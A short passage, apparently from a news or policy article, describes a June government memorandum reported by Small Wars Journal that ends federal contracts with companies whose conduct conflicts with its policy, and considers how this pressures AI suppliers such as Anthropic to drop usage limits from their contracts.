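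According to Small Wars Journal, the June memorandum directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and caps any waiver at one year. So even if Anthropic wins its remaining case, a supplier that wants to keep its federal business has a reason to leave such limits out of its next contract.
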